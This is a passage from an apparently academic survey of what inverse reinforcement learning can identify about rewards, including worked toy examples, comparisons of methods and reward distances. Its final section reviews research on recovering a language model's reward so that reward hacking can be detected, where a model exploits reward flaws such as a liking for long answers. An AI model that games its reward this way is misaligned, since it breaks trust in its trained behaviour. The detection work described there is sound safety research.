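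With two decisions per run, the mouse enters an arm and leaves it. We can then learn from its behaviour only how the arms compare on the sum of the rewards for entering and leaving. With three decisions, the run ends with the mouse entering an arm again, which is enough to compare the three rewards for entering with one another, and likewise the three for leaving. But the mouse always alternates between the junction and an arm, so we could add one number to every reward at the junction and another to every reward in the arms without changing its behaviour.

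This maze could be used to study whether mice prefer cheese to scents, but not whether open junctions frighten them, however many mice ran through it. If the mouse can also stand still, there are ten rewards to learn, and two decisions per run determine all of them up to one constant.

If the cheese disappears once eaten, the state has to record this, and the mouse can never return to a state with cheese. The domain graph is then no longer strongly connected, so the neuroscientist has to test coverability directly. A mouse that can wait at the junction can reach every state-action pair in exactly four steps, which guarantees identifiability with nine decisions. Hunger is harder to handle because, if the reward for cheese could change freely as the mouse fills up, longer runs would only add unknowns. The neuroscientist would then have to keep the runs short or include hunger in the state.

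### Maximum-margin methods

Maximum-margin methods assume that the demonstrator maximises plain reward, so they have no MDP model in the sense of Kim and colleagues. Like Ng and Russell's heuristics, they return the reward under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the largest margin.

In the commuter's bicycle example, the estimated repair cost depends heavily on how "most clearly" is defined. Every repair cost k between 0 and 1.8 fits the commuter's behaviour. With a worn bicycle, the better action's margin is 1.8 − k on the first morning and k on the second. A rule that maximises the smallest margin therefore returns a cost of 0.9. A rule that maximises the sum of the margins over both states and both mornings returns 1.8, because a higher cost widens the margins for a sound bicycle. The true cost is 1, and more data would not bring either estimate closer to it.

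We can use either cost to imitate the commuter in the same environment, but not to infer how much the commuter dislikes the repair shop.

### Maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy methods assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, so their models are proper. What the behaviour identifies then depends on the domain, the horizon and the reward family, as in the earlier sections. (Versions that use the mistaken trajectory formula in random environments also assume, without stating it, that the demonstrator is myopic.)

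One common way to fit the reward is to maximise the likelihood of the observed actions. The other, called min-max, is to find the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the highest achievable reward plus entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two agree given infinite data, so neither can identify more than the other. With finite data they still agree if transitions are deterministic, but if transitions are random they differ by the luck terms from the discussion of weak identifiability. In that case the min-max problem is still convex, and so easier to solve, while the likelihood problem generally is not.

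If the reward family is very flexible, the fitted reward can contain no information beyond the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the family consists of the logarithms of all policies in some class, scaled by the entropy weight, then min-max fitting is the same as behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's policy by supervised learning.

If several rewards give the observed behaviour the same likelihood, the result depends on details such as a penalty on large weights or the starting point of the optimiser. An analyst who wants to interpret the result should at least rerun the method with different settings and check which comparisons stay the same, although the runs could still agree because of a choice that they all share.

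### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it using an assumed behavioural model. If r and r̂ produce the same behaviour, the data have the same probability under both, and

$$\frac{p(r\mid \text{data})}{p(\hat r\mid \text{data})}=\frac{p(r)}{p(\hat r)} .$$

An analyst who considers r nine times as plausible as r̂ at the start will still do so after a million trajectories.

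The infinite-horizon stay-or-move agent with a discount factor of 0.5 earns 1 for staying in L, 2 for staying in R and 0 for moving. Suppose the analyst gives each of these four rewards an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As the data accumulate, the posterior mean approaches 0.3 for staying in L, −0.6 for moving from L, 1.2 for staying in R and −0.9 for moving from R. These values suggest that the agent minds leaving R more than leaving L, although both moves earn 0.

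The full posterior is more informative than its mean. Along the directions of potential shaping, its spread never shrinks below that of the prior, which shows that the data have not reduced uncertainty about the reward there. A report that gives only the mean or the most probable reward omits this information.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that is meant to return a reward free of potential shaping. A classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learner with policy π, while the learner is trained to fool it. The classifier's probability that a transition came from the expert has the form

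$$\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Once the learner matches the expert, the best f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Without the split into g and h, the method would therefore return the trivial reward, the logarithm of the policy. The split helps if transitions are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state. With λ = 1, the softmax rule then gives

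$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

so setting g = r and h = V fits exactly. The function h absorbs the value of future states, and g is supposed to be a reward separated from the dynamics, which the analyst can use in other environments.

Suppose that being in R earns 2 more than being in L and the discount factor is 0.5. The agent stays in R with log odds of 1 and leaves L with the same log odds. To match the agent's probabilities for the two actions in either state, h must be 2 higher in R than in L. To match its probabilities of staying in R and staying in L, g must then also be 2 higher in R, which is the true reward difference.

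The argument also requires that g and h be the only functions that fit, up to constants. Fu and colleagues required the domain to be "decomposable", an early version of the linking condition that Cao and colleagues call reward-decomposability. Cao and colleagues object that the original condition doesn't state precisely what role the agent's actions play, and that on some readings it is too weak. Their kernel condition fixes this. They changed the name because they find "decomposable" an odd word for a domain whose states cannot be split in a certain way.

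This correction extends the result to random transitions, but only as a statement about what the policy determines. The classifier has a separate difficulty there, because the logarithm of the policy doesn't depend on which next state followed, while f does unless h is equal at all the possible next states. In the slippery stay-or-move problem, where an action sometimes has the opposite result, no g and h would fit exactly, even though the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

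The method's kernel condition is usually easy to meet. If we draw the next-state probabilities of two actions at random, it holds with probability one. But real domains have structure, and the condition can fail, as it does in the earlier three-state domain.

The restriction to state-only rewards is harder to defend, because it can be false even when a state-only reward fits the observed behaviour exactly. The earlier agent that earned 1 for staying in R or moving from L behaved exactly like one that earned 2 for being in R, and the method would return the second reward. If a wall blocked the way out of L, so that both actions left the agent there, the first agent would still choose to move 73 per cent of the time, but the learned reward predicts 50 per cent. When no state-only reward fits the policy, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit that keeps the reward's dependence on actions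 small.

### Methods that return the whole feasible set

Another response to ambiguity is to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) added to its theoretical foundations. A natural measure of error is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the other set. The policy and the transition probabilities determine the feasible set, so it is identifiable even though the reward is not. The user then chooses a single reward, or a decision that is safe for every reward in the set.

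Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the approach to several imperfect demonstrators. Let d_k(s,a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, and let ε_k be a known upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The feasible set contains every reward r that satisfies

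$$\max_{d}\; \langle r,d\rangle-\langle r,d_k\rangle\;\le\;\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k,$$

where ⟨r, d⟩ is the average reward under d and the maximum is over all policies. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink. These constraints are linear once the analyst introduces a value for each state, which means that a standard solver can handle them.

A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if its shortfall ε is smaller than the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators never visited, divided by the number of pairs they did visit. If earlier demonstrators visited 200 pairs and the new one spends a tenth of its time on other pairs, ε must be below 0.1/200 = 0.0005 for this guarantee to hold. The threshold is so small because the paper scales rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all pairs.

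The paper gives two guarantees about how close this set comes to the feasible set of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. The first requires some mixture of the observed demonstrators to be almost optimal. The second doesn't require any good demonstrator, but the demonstrators' constraints must together exclude every reward under which the optimal behaviour would score poorly.

The experiments test both cases on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. In one, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so none is good. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward.

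| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy baseline does badly because it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including the mistakes most of them share. This failure comes from its behavioural model, and identifiability under that model could not have prevented it.

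The score in the table has its own weakness, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so would score a perfect zero. A constant reward also belongs to every feasible set of this kind. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoid returning it by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline policy. The returned reward is then useful for training, but this is a margin rule, and like other margin rules it gives only limited evidence about what anyone wants. Their method also needs the limits ε_k, which they treat as settings to tune when the values are unknown.

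### Estimating one chosen reward

If the analyst defines one target among the rewards that fit, they can use ordinary statistics to work out how accurately a finite sample determines it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) does this for soft-optimal agents with an infinite horizon. Its target is the reward with the smallest average square among all those that produce the expert's policy. The average weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. This reward is unique, and the expert's average reward under it is zero. The table compares it with other choices for the stay-or-move agent with a discount factor of 0.5.

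| Choice of reward | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| logarithm of the policy | −0.50 | −0.93 | −0.07 | −2.65 |
| Bayesian mean, with independent normal priors | 0.30 | −0.60 | 1.20 | −0.90 |
| least squares, weighted by the expert's visits | −0.30 | −0.86 | 0.27 | −2.17 |

All four rewards produce the same policy. Belomestny and colleagues state that their target is a representative of the rewards that fit, and that choosing it does not remove the ambiguity among them.

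Their method first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then computes the least-squares reward from it. The second step barely amplifies errors in the first. If the agent's Q-values are a smooth function of a d-dimensional state, with smoothness β (roughly the number of derivatives), the squared error shrinks with the number of observations N about as fast as

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

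With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data when the state has four dimensions and about 64 times as much when it has 20. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same rate for rewards whose shaping term is fixed in advance, so no estimator can improve on this rate in general. These rates assume that the transition probabilities are known. Estimating the reward without them adds errors, which the paper bounds separately.

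A reward is much easier to estimate when it is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and that no method can beat this rate when transitions are deterministic. The same holds for the divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the learned one, for which earlier bounds shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the bound on this divergence tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations, instead of a hundred times as many. With random transitions, it is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

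The fast rate applies to an error that weights each direction in the space of weights by how much information the behaviour carries about it, so an unidentifiable direction gets no weight. In the version of the stay-or-move problem where staying in L earned 5 and the agent hardly ever made a decision in R, a million runs would bring the weighted squared error down to about three in a million, by the large-sample formula. The standard error of the difference between R's two rewards would still be 0.16.

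An analyst can also estimate only what all the fitting rewards agree on, without choosing one of them. Van der Laan and colleagues do this for comparisons between policies. Their estimators have valid confidence intervals even when the policy is learned by flexible machine learning. The estimators also cover an agent that adjusts after losing some of its options, for instance when a platform removes an item from its menu.

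The same technique can produce a confidence interval for the value in an environment with different transition probabilities, using the logarithm of the policy as the reward. The interval is statistically correct for the value under that reward, but another reward that fits the data would give a different value. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the data identify the agent's true value in the new environment.

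### Distances between rewards

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can test a method by comparing the inferred reward with it. The obvious measure is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The next table gives this distance for the stay-or-move agent, along with the STARC distance used earlier to measure the effects of misspecification. The agent's true rewards are (1, 0, 2, 0), in the same order as before.

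| Inferred reward | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 5, 7, 5), the true reward plus 5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| (1.50, 3.07, −0.07, −4.65), which produces the same policy | 6.0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0, −2, 0), the negative of the true reward | 4.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 4, 0), twice the true reward | 2.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.21 |

Ordinary distance scores the negative of the true reward as a better answer than a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. STARC avoids this by comparing the smallest equivalent version of each reward and ignoring scale. The smallest equivalent version of the true reward here is (0.3, −0.6, 1.2, −0.9), which is also the Bayesian mean.

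EPIC, an older distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), removes potential shaping without using the transition probabilities. It replaces r with

$$r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S, A and S′ are drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping term cancels in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The correlation ignores added constants and positive scaling.

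EPIC thus ignores changes to the reward that are harmless in every environment, while STARC ignores those that are harmless in one given environment. They disagree about two possible rewards for the commuter with a sound bicycle. The first is 2 whatever happens to the bicycle, and the second is 3 if it stays sound and −2 if it wears out. STARC treats these rewards as equal because both average 2 at the current rate of wear. EPIC treats them as different, which is appropriate if the rate of wear might change, but it would penalise a method for missing a difference that no behaviour in the original environment could reveal.

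The right distance therefore ignores exactly those differences between rewards that don't matter for the intended use. Both of these distances ignore scale, so they give a perfect score to a learned reward that is twice the true one. That is fine for finding the best policy, but not for predicting how often a soft-optimal agent will make mistakes, since doubling the reward makes the agent more consistent.

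### Matching the demonstrator's return

Many experiments test the inferred reward indirectly, by training a new agent on it and checking whether the agent earns as much true reward as the demonstrator. Failure indicates a problem with the model, the data or the training. Success shows that the inferred reward is adequate for imitation in that environment, but not that it is the demonstrator's reward, since every reward that fits the policy passes the test, including the logarithm of the policy.

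Success doesn't even show that the new agent behaves like the demonstrator. In the two-decision stay-or-move problem, an agent that always stays in L earns the same return as one that moves to R and stays there.

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review how transport researchers infer preferences from the routes and daily schedules people choose. They warn that matching observed paths is different from recovering preferences, and that a reward which reproduces today's traffic may not predict the effect of a toll or a road closure. They therefore grade evidence by what it can test. Unseen journeys from the same network test prediction, and journeys from another network test transfer. To test whether a method recovers preferences, researchers need an actual intervention or simulated data with known parameters.

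By this standard, the field has good evidence for planning on large networks and for learning rewards that vary with context, but Tran and colleagues find little evidence from real interventions or from transfer between networks. They also point out that even a perfectly known reward has to be combined with a model of how drivers affect one another, because drivers who change roads in response to a toll also change the congestion.

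### Rewards behind language models

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover that reward from the model's outputs before and after this training. They want to detect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward, such as a preference for long answers.

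They assume that training maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Each prompt is a starting state, and the model is proper because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. It is also weakly identifiable, because the behaviour determines the reward up to one constant per prompt. An observer can learn how much better one answer to a question is than another, but not whether the reward model likes answers about cooking more than answers about law.

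Their training procedure has the same limitation. It teaches a network to score one response from the trained model above several from the original model, all to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so training cannot determine that number. The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because the scores estimate the reward divided by β, and someone who sees only the outputs does not know β.

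Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 in their results table, although they report at least 0.89 in every case in their introduction. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise preferences. Comparisons within a prompt are the fairer test, because a correlation across prompts also depends on the undetermined constants.

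They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. A judge preferred these to the original trained models in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean the two were indistinguishable. This test is a version of matching the demonstrator, and the result supports using the recovered rewards for imitation.

Detecting reward hacking places stricter requirements on the reward. Beigi and colleagues split each score into contributions from interpretable features and flag the features whose contributions are unusually high on known examples of hacking compared with ordinary responses. Every score includes an arbitrary constant that depends on the prompt, and this constant can be part of the contributions from features that respond to the prompt's topic. If the hacked examples come from different prompts than the ordinary ones, such a feature could be flagged even if it is unrelated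 to hacking. Comparing responses to the same prompt would remove the problem. In their tests, the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses well, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Working out which words in a response earned the reward would be harder still. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token makes the text longer, so the model never returns to an earlier text. Moving reward from one token to the next doesn't change the total for any response, so the behaviour stays the same. The domain graph is a tree, and strong identifiability fails however many responses the observer collects.
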